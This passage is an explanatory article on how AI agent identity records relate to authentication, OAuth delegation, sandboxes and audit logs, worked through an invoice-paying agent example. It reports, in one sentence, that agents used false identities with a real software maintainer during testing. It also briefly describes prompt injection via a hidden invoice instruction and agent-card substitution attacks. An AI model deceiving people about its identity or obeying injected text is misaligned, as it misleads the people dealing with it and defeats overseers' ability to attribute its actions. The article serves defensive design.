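# How agent identity metadata relates to authentication, authorisation, sandboxing and logging

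## What is agent identity metadata, and which questions do the other layers answer?

An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service, until it has finished a task. Agent identity metadata is information that describes a particular agent to the people and systems dealing with it: who operates it, which model version it runs on, who it acts for, which certifications it holds and what has gone wrong with it before. It is comparable to an aircraft's tail number, which operators and regulators use to look up the maintenance and incident history of one aeroplane rather than every aeroplane of that type.

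*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists three uses for agent identifiers and their credentials. They help the other party to a transaction check whom it is dealing with, an investigator attribute an action to an agent afterwards, and an operator intervene when an agent malfunctions. An identity record isn't enough for any of these uses, because somebody must also run the check, keep the log and be able to stop the agent. Engineers usually picture the systems that do these jobs as layers around the agent: authentication, authorisation, a sandbox, an audit log and human review.

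### What an identity record holds

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI ID as a container for an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance of an AI system. An instance corresponds to a user and a history of interaction, so two people's ChatGPT sessions are separate instances. Asking the chatbot to regenerate an answer also creates a new instance, because the conversation can now branch.

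Identifying single sessions is useful because two sessions with the same model can behave differently. Their users may have given different instructions, an attacker may have hijacked one of them, or one may have malfunctioned. Someone investigating a complaint about one session needs to find that session. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier that has a part that all instances of a system share, followed by a part unique to the instance. If a customer fine-tunes the system (trains it further on new data), the shared part changes, with a link back to the original.

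An attribute is any information that could pertain to the instance. These attributes are the identity metadata, and Chan and colleagues sort them into four kinds:

- Behaviour, such as earlier incidents.
- Properties, such as evaluation results or the system card, the developer's document on what a system can do and how it performed in tests.
- Context, such as the agent's external memory or its system prompt, the standing instructions under which it runs.
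- Relationships to other instances, such as the agent that started this one or the agents that it has started.

An attribute such as an incident history can be narrow or broad. It might cover one instance, one user, all dealings between hospitals and a given version of a model, or every version of that model. Chan and colleagues suggest that a first implementation include only a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and links to ancestor and descendant instances. They would attach a user's identity only where the stakes are high, because recording it could otherwise expose people for little benefit.

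Later work lists the metadata differently. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) groups attributes as algorithmic, behavioural, cryptographic, and concerned with delegation and ownership. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, want a record to identify the instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the scope and duration of its authority, and the evidence needed to reconstruct its actions later. The lists seem to differ because they are meant for different users. Chan and colleagues write for a stranger deciding whether to deal with an agent, who would want test results and past incidents. The record Surapani and colleagues describe is for the system that decides whether to allow a specific tool call, which must check whose authority the agent is using.

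API tokens, user accounts and system cards resemble agent IDs but don't meet the definition. An API token, the string that a customer's software presents to an online service, usually identifies a user or a device at that service and doesn't identify the agent at other services. A user account distinguishes Ana's activity from her colleague's, but it doesn't distinguish between two agents that Ana runs. A system card describes a model but doesn't identify any particular instance of it.

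Another weakness of a bare identifier is that anyone can copy it. An agent therefore also needs a credential, which is data that lets it prove control of the identifier, usually with a cryptographic key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, makes this a requirement. A credential does not necessarily prove that the agent's description is accurate. For example, a valid key can show that a request comes from agent 7f3a, but not that the incident history filed under 7f3a is complete. Chan and colleagues also distinguish a verifiable ID from an accurate one, because the author of an authentic record may have linked it to the wrong documents.

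Sources also differ on what an "agent identifier" identifies. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, a running piece of software, and assign it exactly one identifier that stays stable for the lifetime of that workload identity. One workload could serve many users in many sessions, and its identifier would then cover many instances in the 2024 sense. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for IDs that distinguish instances, so that an investigator can separate the actions of otherwise identical agents. This matters most on platforms that host many agent instances for each customer. For these platforms, Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, gives each agent an opaque identifier that the platform never reassigns.

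### One payment through the layers

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. The invoice agent reads a mailbox and pays existing suppliers up to €5,000 per invoice on behalf of Ana, a clerk in the accounts department. Anything beyond that needs Ana's approval. When necessary, the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to read the PDFs attached to the emails and return the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. One morning an existing supplier sends an invoice for €6,200.

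The identity record already exists. It holds the identifier for this run of the agent, the company as operator, the model version, the manager who owns the agent, Ana as the user, and one earlier incident, a double payment in March. It also links to the sub-agent's record.

The sub-agent opens the PDF in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In this one, the sub-agent can reach only that file and its language model, not the payment service or the rest of the internet. If the file contains malicious code, the damage should stay inside the sandbox. The sandbox doesn't check whether the invoice is genuine.

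Now the invoice agent asks the payment service to pay €6,200. The service authenticates the request by checking the agent's credential, which shows that the request comes from the invoice agent and not from another program using its name. To decide whether the payment is authorised, the service compares the request with the authority that Ana delegated, which the agent presents in an access token. The supplier is on the list, but the service refuses the payment because the amount is over the limit. It would have allowed a €3,000 payment.

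Ana receives an approval request with the supplier, the amount, the account number and the invoice. She recognises the order and approves the payment, and the service carries it out. The audit log has an entry for each decision, including the refusal at the limit and Ana's approval. The entries record the agent's identifier, Ana's name, the action and the times. Six months later, an auditor can use the identifier to look up the identity record and find which model version was running that morning.

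| Layer | Question it answers | When it acts | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity record | Which agent is this, who runs it, for whom does it act, and what do others know about it? | The operator creates it before the task; other systems consult it during and after | Whether its entries are true, or what the agent may do |
| Authentication | Does this request come from the agent that the identifier names? | When the agent connects or sends a request | Whether the agent may make the request, or what prompted it |
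| Authorisation | May this agent take this action for this person? | Before the action runs | Whether a permitted action is wise, or fits what the person had in mind |
| Sandbox | Which files, network addresses and system functions can the program reach? | While the program runs | Whether a payment sent over an open connection is legitimate |
| Audit log | What happened, and under whose authority? | Entries accumulate during the task; people read them afterwards | Anything that happened outside the logged path |
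| Human review | Does a responsible person accept this action? | Before the action, or in a later check | Whatever the reviewer does not see or does not check |

The last column matters most in practice because people tend to assume that one layer does another's job. Surapani and colleagues call authentication "necessary but insufficient" because knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may act for a given person or task. They make a similar point about sandboxes, which may stop a command that wipes a disk but cannot determine whether the user's task covers sending a particular email. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, notes that an authorisation policy can forbid actions known to be harmful but does not establish whether a permitted action is a good idea. For example, the invoice agent could pay a €4,900 invoice for goods that never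 arrived without failing any automated check.

### Where three designs put identity

The payment passed through the layers in chronological order. Designers arrange the layers according to how they depend on each other, and three designs published between July and October 2026 arrange them in different ways.

Kasselman and colleagues, six authors from companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, describe a conceptual model called an "Agent Identity Management System". The identifier is at the bottom, followed by credentials, the provisioning of credentials, authentication, authorisation and monitoring. Each level depends on guarantees from those beneath it, and policy and compliance run alongside the whole stack. Permissions, delegations and log entries all refer to an agent by its identifier, so an unstable identifier would make all of them unreliable. Pieter Kasselman gave the same order at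 a meeting of the IETF's workload-identity group, where he said that identity has to come before anyone can reason about authorisation, according to the minutes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). That group has since adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a successor, so the details may still change.

The stack has no sandbox layer, mainly because the draft concerns authentication and authorisation. The closest equivalent is a check during provisioning, when the issuing system may examine the agent's software, configuration and runtime environment before it issues a credential. A company could use this check to refuse a credential to an invoice agent that runs outside its sandbox, but it would still need a separate mechanism to confine the agent.

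Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 primary sources and arrived at four layers: identity, delegation, enforcement and audit. They give delegation its own layer because they think many failures begin when authority passes from a person to an agent and then to a sub-agent without being narrowed. The enforcement layer contains enforcement points, which are components that allow or block an action before it runs. The sandbox is one of at least six places to put an enforcement point.

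Podala Narasimha's framework is for agents that run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for operating software across many machines. It starts from the harsher assumption that an attacker already controls the agent. The framework has seven layers: identity, authorisation, execution isolation, network limits, a gateway that checks tool calls, protection of data and secrets, and detection. Governance, including human approval, applies to all seven. The paper argues for this design using worked attack scenarios and reports no measured attack rates or costs.

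| | Kasselman and colleagues | Surapani and colleagues | Podala Narasimha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The bottom of the stack: identifier, credentials, provisioning | The first of four layers | The first of seven layers |
| Permission | Authorisation | Delegation, then enforcement | Authorisation layer and tool gateway, with the user's delegated authority under identity |
| Sandbox | No layer | One location for an enforcement point | A layer of its own |
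| Log | Monitoring, at the top | Audit layer | Gateway and detection layers |
| Human approval | Part of authorisation | Part of enforcement | Governance, across all layers |

All three start from identity, but they disagree about how much the word covers. Podala Narasimha includes the user's delegated authority in identity, while Surapani and colleagues treat it as a separate layer. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, also counts authorisation and audit logging as functions of agent identity management. Identity in that broad sense enforces a great deal, but only by definition. It is more informative to use "identity layer" only for the systems that issue, store, update and withdraw identity records. The claim is then that identity supplies the name to which a rule or log entry attaches, and enforces nothing itself.

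Surapani and colleagues rate ten families of security mechanism, and their ratings fit this claim closely. Five families help to attribute an action to the people behind it, including workload identity and OAuth, the common web standard for delegated access. All five are rated "none" for runtime enforcement. The four families that do enforce, including access-control models and sandboxes, are all rated "none" for attribution. This split is suspiciously clean, partly because of definitions. A service that rejects an expired OAuth token has blocked something, but Surapani and colleagues reserve "enforcement" for an independent control that can deny or alter the specific call. Two of the paper's authors also based the ratings on their judgement of the literature they reviewed, not on a test.

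Podala Narasimha's table of ten threats also supports this. Identity is a primary control against two of them, untraceable actions and confused deputies. A confused deputy is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own. Identity is a supporting control against four other threats and plays no part against the remaining four. The table assigns one of those last four, a rogue agent posing as a trusted one, mainly to the gateway, although it looks like an identity problem. This is presumably because the gateway checks the caller's credential.

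Revocation is a hard case for the claim because it looks like identity enforcing something. An operator can stop an agent by withdrawing its identity, and Podala Narasimha builds the emergency stop partly on that step. According to the paper, this works because the agent can act only through components that check it, and those components now refuse it. If the invoice agent also held a password for the bank's website, withdrawing its identity at the payment service would leave that second route open.

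## When can a receiver believe what an agent's identity record says?

When the payment service receives the invoice agent's identity record, it has some data from the network and no direct view of the agent that sent it. Chan and colleagues set out four conditions that must hold before a receiver can trust such a record:

1. The record that arrives is the one its author created.
2. The claimed author really is the author.
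3. The record belongs to the instance that presents it.
4. The receiver trusts the author.

An attacker can break any of the first three, and Chan and colleagues name a threat for each. In tampering, the attacker changes the record on its way to the receiver, for instance by deleting the double payment from the invoice agent's history. In ID spoofing, the attacker writes a new record and passes it off as the company's. In instance spoofing, the attacker takes the company's genuine record and uses it for their own agent. Chan and colleagues call an ID system verifiable if it defends against all three.

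Existing technology covers much of this. TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, lets the receiver detect tampering in transit. Digital signatures guard against ID spoofing. The author signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The receiver still has to know that the public key belongs to the company, which a trusted third party can confirm.

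Instance spoofing is harder, because a perfect copy of a genuine record passes both of those checks. The defence is to bind the record to each of the agent's outputs. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching statements of origin to photographs and other content, as a model for this. Over a long exchange, each binding could also link cryptographically to the one before.

If these defences fail, an attacker's agent might send spam under the invoice agent's record, and investigators might then accuse the company. Chan and colleagues worry that a wrongly accused user may lack the expertise to point out the flaw in the ID system, so they advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence. Owners can also lend their IDs. The only deterrent the paper mentions is that a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation.

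### How the invoice agent gets its credential

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues describes how an agent could prove its identifier with standards that companies already use for other software. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely deployed system for naming running programs and giving them credentials. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is the IETF's more general model, and a SPIFFE identifier counts as a WIMSE identifier. Both kinds of identifier have a trust domain, such as a company, and a name unique within it.

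For the invoice agent, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The company's platform starts the agent, which has no credential yet.
2. A provisioning service examines the agent and its runtime environment, including the machine it runs on and what the platform reports about it.
3. If the results satisfy the company's policy, the service issues a credential that binds the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key and includes an expiry time.
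4. When the agent contacts the payment service, it presents the credential and proves that it holds the private key, without revealing the key.
5. Before the credential expires, the provisioning service assesses the agent again and issues a new one.

The draft calls step 2 "posture assessment". The result can determine whether the agent gets a credential, which attributes go into the credential, how long it lasts and which identifier the agent gets. The draft leaves the choice of checks to each company. A single signal from the platform may be enough for a low-risk agent, while an agent that moves money might need several independent signals, including evidence from the machine's hardware.

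These checks describe the agent as it was when the credential was issued. If somebody changes the agent's software ten minutes later, the credential still works until it expires or the company withdraws it. A short lifetime reduces this risk and limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. Kasselman and colleagues present short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation.

The draft forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials. If the model had access, an attacker could trick it into disclosing them by hiding an instruction in an invoice. The ordinary software around the model has to hold the key and do the signing. Companies can also keep the key in dedicated hardware, which makes it harder to steal, but the draft doesn't require this.

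This design still doesn't fully meet the third condition. A SPIFFE or WIMSE credential identifies a workload, which may serve many users, so it doesn't show whose session a request came from. The payment service would have to trust the program to supply the correct session number, unless the company gives each run its own credential.

### Proving the identifier across a network

In ordinary TLS, only the server proves who it is. When the agent and the payment service set up a mutual TLS connection, each presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The service can then attribute every request on that connection to the invoice agent. This works well if the agent connects directly to the service.

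Many companies put a proxy, gateway or load balancer between the agent and the payment service. It often ends the agent's TLS connection, reads the request and opens a new connection to the service. The service then receives the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's, because the agent proved control of its key only to the proxy. The proxy could add the agent's name to the request, but the service would have to rely on the proxy to report it correctly. That may be acceptable inside one company, but it's a weaker basis for trust when a bank receives requests through somebody else's gateway.

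Signing the message avoids this by putting the proof in the request itself. Kasselman and colleagues describe two ways to do it:

- A WIMSE proof token is a small signed document that travels with the request. It names the intended receiver and contains an expiry time, a unique number and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the agent's credential.
- An HTTP message signature covers parts of the request, including a digest of its body. If a proxy changed a payment from €3,000 to €30,000, the signature would no longer match.

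The receiver can check either one after the request has passed through several proxies.

A message signature protects only the parts it covers. According to the draft, signing the "request target" usually covers the path and query but not the host, which the sender must sign separately. A signature also doesn't encrypt the message, so the invoice agent still needs TLS to keep the supplier's bank details private.

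Unlike mutual TLS, a message signature isn't tied to one connection, so somebody who copies a valid payment request might be able to send it again and have the company pay twice. Receivers can limit this by accepting each message only for a short time and rejecting any that is addressed to somebody else or carries a unique number they have already seen. Many deployments authenticate both the connection and the message.

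### What the receiver has to take on trust

From these checks, the payment service knows only that whoever controls a certain key sent the request and that nobody has altered the signed parts. The identity record contains much more, and the reasons for believing its entries vary.

A receiver can verify some entries in an identity record by calculation. Others depend on an issuer, a party that vouches for an entry by signing it. The rest are declarations by the agent or its operator, with no independent support. The same entry can be better supported in one record than in another, depending on who checked it.

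| Entry or claim | Why the payment service might believe it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The holder of this key signed the request | Proved: the signature matches | A thief may have the key |
| The key belongs to the invoice agent | Vouched for by the company's provisioning service | The service may have given the key to the wrong program |
| The agent runs a particular model version | Vouched for if the issuer examined it, otherwise declared | The operator may have entered the wrong version |
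| The agent's only incident is a double payment in March | Vouched for if an incident database signed the entry, otherwise declared | Nobody may have reported the others |
| The agent "handles payments safely" | Declared | The claim may have no basis at all |

A receiver has to trust an issuer even for the agent's name. Cryptography links a message to a key, but the receiver relies on the provisioning service for the claim that the key belongs to the invoice agent. The fourth condition, trust in the author, is therefore very important. Chan and colleagues set it aside because of the social questions involved, and they also leave out whether a record's attributes are accurate.

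A signed credential can make a declaration look better supported than it is. Kasselman and colleagues include "operator assertions" among the signals that a provisioning service may use, and they allow credentials to carry extra attributes. A model version could appear in a signed credential because somebody at the company typed it into a form. The signature would be valid, and the receiver could not tell that the version was only a declaration unless it knew what the issuer checks before signing.

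The model version is hard to check for another reason. If another company hosts the invoice agent's model, the provisioning service can check which model the agent's software requests but not which one the host actually runs, so only the host could vouch for the version.

Declarations are the weakest of the three because an agent can make them up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that agents had used false identities with a real software maintainer during testing.

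### A safety certification on an Agent Card

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different makers find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured file that describes the agent. Suppose a supplier wants its billing agent to send invoices to the invoice agent instead of to the mailbox. The billing agent reads the invoice agent's card and finds the words "certified safe for handling payments".

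The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines fields for the agent's name, description, provider, version, network addresses, login methods and skills, among others, but none for a certification. The company would have to put the claim in the free-text description or in an extension, an optional addition with its own format. The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept", and a certification written into the description is no better supported. If the card is unsigned, the claim is a declaration by whoever controls the file.

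The card has an optional field for signatures. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains how to check them in version 1.0 of the protocol. The signer converts the card to a canonical form, with fixed field order and spacing, so that identical content always produces identical data to sign. A client that receives the card converts it the same way, obtains the public key identified in the signature's header and uses that key to check the signature.

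AG2's *card signing*, a documentation page for an agent-building framework, describes how an attacker who substitutes a card could direct calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the agent lacks. A signature helps the client detect all three changes. It also stays with the card after somebody stores the card or passes it through a registry, whereas TLS protects only the connection over which the card arrived.

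However, a client mustn't accept any key that the header points to. An attacker could write a false card, sign it with their own key and point the header to that key, and the signature would check out. AG2 therefore describes the signature as binding the card to "a key the client already trusts". According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a post from the software vendor API7, the client or its gateway needs a policy on which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do about revoked keys or cards.

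According to the same post, the specification allows publishers to sign cards, and clients should verify any signature that is present. An attacker who can't forge the company's signature might therefore remove it and alter the card. A client that accepts unsigned cards would have nothing to verify, so the supplier would need to require a signed card from any agent that receives its bank details.

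Suppose the company did sign the card and the billing agent has the right key. The signature shows that the company published the claim about certification, but not that anybody certified the agent. The company is vouching for its own product, which may satisfy a supplier that has dealt with it for years but isn't independent evidence.

A certificate signed by the auditor would be better evidence. The billing agent could check that it recognises the auditor, that the certificate covers this agent and version, and that the auditor hasn't withdrawn it. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, proposes something close to this for the card as a whole. An issuer would sign the card and bind it to a key, so the agent presenting it could prove the card is its own. The agent could also disclose only the entries a particular receiver needs. The draft was due to expire on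 1 September 2026 and is not part of A2A.

A verifiable certification can still contain mistakes, even with an auditor's signature. Chan and colleagues add that readers can misjudge what a test result means. An agent that passed its tests on tidy English invoices might do badly with scanned German ones, even though everything on its certificate is true.

A signature does not make an attribute current. It remains mathematically valid as long as the signed data stays the same, even if the agent has since changed. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original system card. A signature on that card would have remained valid. An expiry date would limit how long an old claim can circulate, and regular audits could catch errors before that date.

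A trusted third party could also certify the agent immediately before it is used. Chan and colleagues imagine this party reading the agent's interaction history, looking for prompt injection (text that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions) and adding a certification to the agent's ID. The supplier would learn more about the agent's present state from this than from last year's audit. But the third party would see everything the invoice agent had read in the company's mailbox, which is a privacy problem. They suggest running behavioural tests on the agent instead and linking the results to its ID.

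### How deployed tool servers authenticate

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The programs that offer the tools are called MCP servers. Several researchers have measured how these servers handle credentials, and their results give some idea of how much practice differs from the methods above.

Skverer (2025) reported in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* that 53% of servers relied on static API keys or access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. Skverer works for Astrix, a company that sells credential management for agents. The team collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify their README files. The model put 26.4% of the servers in an "unknown" category, so the true shares could be quite different.

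These figures describe the credentials that a tool server uses to reach the services behind it, such as GitHub or a database. They also don't measure whether the server checks the agents that call it. A server could use OAuth for GitHub and still accept requests from anyone.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the better evidence on the connection between agent and server, in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 candidates, then sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 live servers that replied correctly. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication, 29.00% used a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

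Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers, and most seemed to be tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the 40.55% doesn't mean that two in five important services are open to everyone. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let any caller query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

A later study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), tested 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. Some of those servers may still require a key, so the share without any authentication could be lower. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. The gap is probably due to which servers each study reached, since Padilla's sample is much smaller and drew partly on sites where developers share code. In one comparison, 41.6% of the servers Padilla had confirmed were gone three days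 later, which suggests that many were short-lived projects.

Static keys are a weak form of authentication. Kasselman and colleagues call them an "antipattern" for agent identity because they usually last a long time, work for anyone who copies them and don't identify the caller. On roughly 70% of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found, a caller presents either nothing or a static key that every agent in a company may share. Even if the invoice agent had an excellent identity record, such a server could not reliably connect that record with a request.

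OAuth does better in principle, but Zhou and colleagues found at least one security flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested, 325 in total. Many could lead to leaked data or a stolen account. The result may not apply to all 2,428 OAuth servers in the study. The team tested only servers that let new clients register automatically, and it had to leave out 316 candidates with strict enterprise access controls, which may well be better protected.

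Flaws were also most common in automatic registration, affecting 96.6% of the tested servers. Automatic registration lets a client, the program through which an agent connects, sign itself up without prior arrangement. This is convenient because no server operator could register every desktop application and coding tool by hand. But the client generally supplies its own name when it registers, so that name is only a declaration. Since November 2025, the preferred method in the MCP specification has instead been for the client to publish its description at a web address that also serves as its identifier. The server can then at least connect the description to whoever controls that address.

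## How does a known agent come to hold permission?

The newly deployed invoice agent can prove its identifier to the payment service, but the service should still refuse to pay anybody on that basis alone. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, the service has to decide whether this agent may take this action, for this person or company, at this time.

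Proof that Ana has logged in doesn't show that the agent has permission either. Surapani and colleagues warn against mistaking an OpenID Connect assertion, a signed statement about who a user is, for permission to call a tool. They also say that the language model's choice of a tool is not an authorisation decision. The model can propose a payment, but something outside the model has to decide whether to allow it. For the agent to have permission, somebody with authority over the company's money has to pass part of that authority to the agent, which is called delegation.

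### Ana approves and the agent collects a token

OAuth handles this delegation by separating four parties. Ana is the user and the invoice agent is the client. The payment service is the resource server, which controls what the client wants to use. The authorisation server takes Ana's approval and issues the access token. Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's authorisation code flow when a person delegates to an agent:

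1. The invoice agent sends Ana's browser to the company's authorisation server with a request for permission to make payments.
2. Ana logs in there, preferably with a passkey or another method that resists phishing, and approves the request.
3. The server sends a code back to the agent through the browser.
4. The agent contacts the server directly, authenticates with its own credential and trades the code for an access token.
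5. The agent presents the token to the payment service when it wants to pay an invoice.

Ana and the agent authenticate at different times with different credentials. Ana's password never reaches the agent. A thief who copied the code from her browser would also need the agent's credential to redeem it.

An agent that doesn't act for a specific user, such as one that reconciles the accounts every night, can request a token on its own behalf. The payment service then has no user limits to apply, so the agent's permissions have to be narrow enough on their own.

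For this flow to work, the agent must also know which permissions to request. Ana's instruction was "pay the invoices", and something has to turn that into a list of services and kinds of access before step 1. Kasselman and colleagues call the instruction a "mission", and their draft doesn't cover how to translate it into permissions.

### What the token contains

Decoded, the invoice agent's token might look like this:

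```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent-7f3a",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "payments.write",
  "exp": 1791367200
}
```

Each line is a claim:

- `sub`, the subject, is the person for whom the agent acts.
- `client_id` is the agent that collected the token.
- `aud`, the audience, is the service that should accept it. The company's document store should turn it away.
- `scope` is the kind of access that Ana approved.
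- `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026.

The authorisation server signs the claims, so the payment service can check them without contacting it. Some servers instead issue a meaningless string, and the receiving service has to look up the claims through the authorisation server. Kasselman and colleagues prefer this method when the claims would reveal more about Ana than the service needs.

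A service can refuse a request even when the token is valid. Podala Narasimha recommends that it allow only what both the user and the agent are allowed to do. If Ana is allowed to run the payroll but the agent isn't, the agent can't run it for her. The rule also stops an intern who isn't allowed to pay suppliers from getting one paid through an agent that is. The service can apply this rule only if the token identifies both the user and the agent.

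### A token for the sub-agent

The PDF sub-agent has to fetch an attachment from the document store. If the invoice agent hands over its own token, the store should reject it because the token is for a different audience. Worse, a program that opens strangers' PDFs would then hold permission to make payments.

The standard alternative is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (also known as RFC 8693), define. The invoice agent authenticates to the authorisation server, submits the token it holds for Ana and asks for a new one under which the sub-agent will act. If the company's policy allows it, the server might issue this:

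```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "pdf-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent-7f3a" }
  },
  "aud": "document-store",
  "scope": "files.read",
  "file": "invoice-0412.pdf",
  "exp": 1791364200
}
```

Ana is still the token's subject. The outer `act` (actor) claim identifies the party now using the token, and the inner one identifies the agent that called that party. The document store can therefore identify the sub-agent as the one requesting the file, the invoice agent as the one that called the sub-agent, and Ana as the source of their authority.

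Under the standard, the inner claim identifies earlier actors for information only. Token exchange also doesn't define how a receiver should check a path that has passed through several exchanges. A store would therefore need its own rules to refuse files to sub-agents of a certain parent.

Services also have to know which claim in a token contains the agent's identifier. It was in `client_id` in the first token and is in `act` in this one, and South mentions `azp` as another possible place. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's draft for the IETF, notes that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across the different kinds of token, and proposes one.

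### How Ana or the agent disappears

Token exchange also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies Ana and omits the agent. A company gets the same result with less effort by giving the agent Ana's password. The result is also the same when an agent operates a browser in which Ana has logged in, and South points out that such an agent bypasses the controls companies have built around their APIs.

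| What the caller presents | Can the service identify Ana? | Can it identify the agent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's password | Yes, apparently acting in person | No | The agent can do everything Ana can |
| An API key that the whole department uses | No | No | The service can apply only the limits set for the key |
| A token that identifies only the last program in the chain | No | Only the last one | The service can't apply Ana's limits |
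| A token with `sub` and `act` | Yes | Yes | The service can apply both sets of limits |

*AI Identity* argues that using unmodified OAuth for agents leads to either impersonation or overly broad API keys. That seems too strong for a single agent, since the token Ana approved is an ordinary OAuth token and identifies both her and the agent. The argument is stronger for chains of agents. According to the paper, OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that one client calls one resource server. The second assumption fails as soon as the invoice agent starts a sub-agent.

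Surapani and colleagues describe how a tool call loses its link to Ana. The main agent summarises her task, gives part of the summary to a sub-agent and lets it call a tool with a credential for the machine or program the sub-agent runs on. The tool can authenticate the call, but it receives nothing that connects the call with Ana, so it can't check whether she had permission or whether she delegated it.

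The problem can also begin at a tool, such as a payment service that needs to call the company's bank. Kasselman and colleagues call it an antipattern to simply forward the token received from the agent, because every service that receives the token could steal or misuse it. They want the payment service to exchange it for a new token addressed to the bank. If the bank has its own authorisation server, the payment service first exchanges its token for a signed grant, then presents the grant to the bank's server and receives a token that the bank accepts. This works only if the bank's server trusts the server that signed the grant.

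### Attenuation: passing on less authority

Each time authority is delegated, the recipient should get only what it needs for its part of the task. Security researchers call this narrowing attenuation. The sub-agent's token is attenuated in four ways: it works at a different service, allows reading but not payments, covers one file, and expires at 09:10 instead of 10:00.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, would require a reduction in scope at every delegation step and a check of the whole chain. The reduction is set as a ceiling, so nobody can pass on more permission than they hold. A ceiling alone wouldn't protect the company much, because a PDF reader could still inherit the invoice agent's full permission to pay. Each agent's permission also has to be limited to what its subtask needs. For example, Surapani and colleagues say that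 an agent asked to summarise documents should not inherit permission to change them.

South compares the two main ways to produce a narrower token. In token exchange, the agent asks the authorisation server for each narrower token. This lets the company control policy in one place, but every sub-agent adds a delay. The other way is to use Macaroons or Biscuits, token formats designed to let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The invoice agent could take a Biscuit for the document store, add "only invoice-0412.pdf" and pass it on immediately. However, tokens narrowed this way are harder to withdraw, since the issuer may not know that they exist.

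A restriction helps only if the receiving service can interpret it. The `file` claim in the sub-agent's token is invented, and a document store that does not support it might apply only `files.read` and return any file that Ana can open. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about the restrictions in Macaroons.

### Transaction tokens inside a service

The payment service may consist of several smaller programs, one to check the supplier, another to update the ledger and a third to send the money. If they pass the invoice agent's access token to each other, a copy might end up in a log file or a crash report. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds the copy and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. Nothing in the token prevents this, because Ana approved payments in general.

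The service can instead exchange the access token for a short-lived transaction token as soon as the request arrives. The new token identifies the user and the caller, and includes a unique transaction number and details such as the amount. If the request was to pay one supplier €3,000, the token can't be used to pay €30,000 or to make a second payment. The programs inside the service also won't accept it as an access token, so a thief could do little with it.

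*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a format designed for calls within one trusted domain, such as a company's own systems, so the format doesn't by itself carry Ana's identity to an outside bank. The standard is fairly close to completion. The IETF's OAuth group has reached consensus on the draft and has set a December 2026 milestone for submitting it to the body that approves standards.

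*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual's draft, extends the idea to several agents. Whenever the work moves from one agent to another, a central service replaces the token and updates a separate claim about the agents' context, but leaves the `sub` and `act` claims as they were at the start of the transaction. A program that read only `act` would therefore find the invoice agent even while the sub-agent was doing the work, whereas after a token exchange it would find the sub-agent. Both conventions are reasonable, but a company that mixes them could attribute an action to the wrong agent.

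### Identity metadata in access rules

So far the payment service has used only the identifier from the agent's identity record. The other fields become useful when the company writes a rule such as "only agents with a named owner and an approved model version may pay".

Many companies assign permissions by role. The invoice agent might have the role "accounts assistant", which includes making payments. Surapani and colleagues consider roles too coarse for deciding on single tool calls, because the right answer may depend on the customer, the sensitivity of the data or the state of the case. Attribute-based access control compares facts about the caller, the action, the object and the circumstances with a rule. For the invoice agent, the rule might be:

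```
allow the payment if
    the agent has a named owner
    and its model version is on the approved list
    and the supplier is on the supplier list
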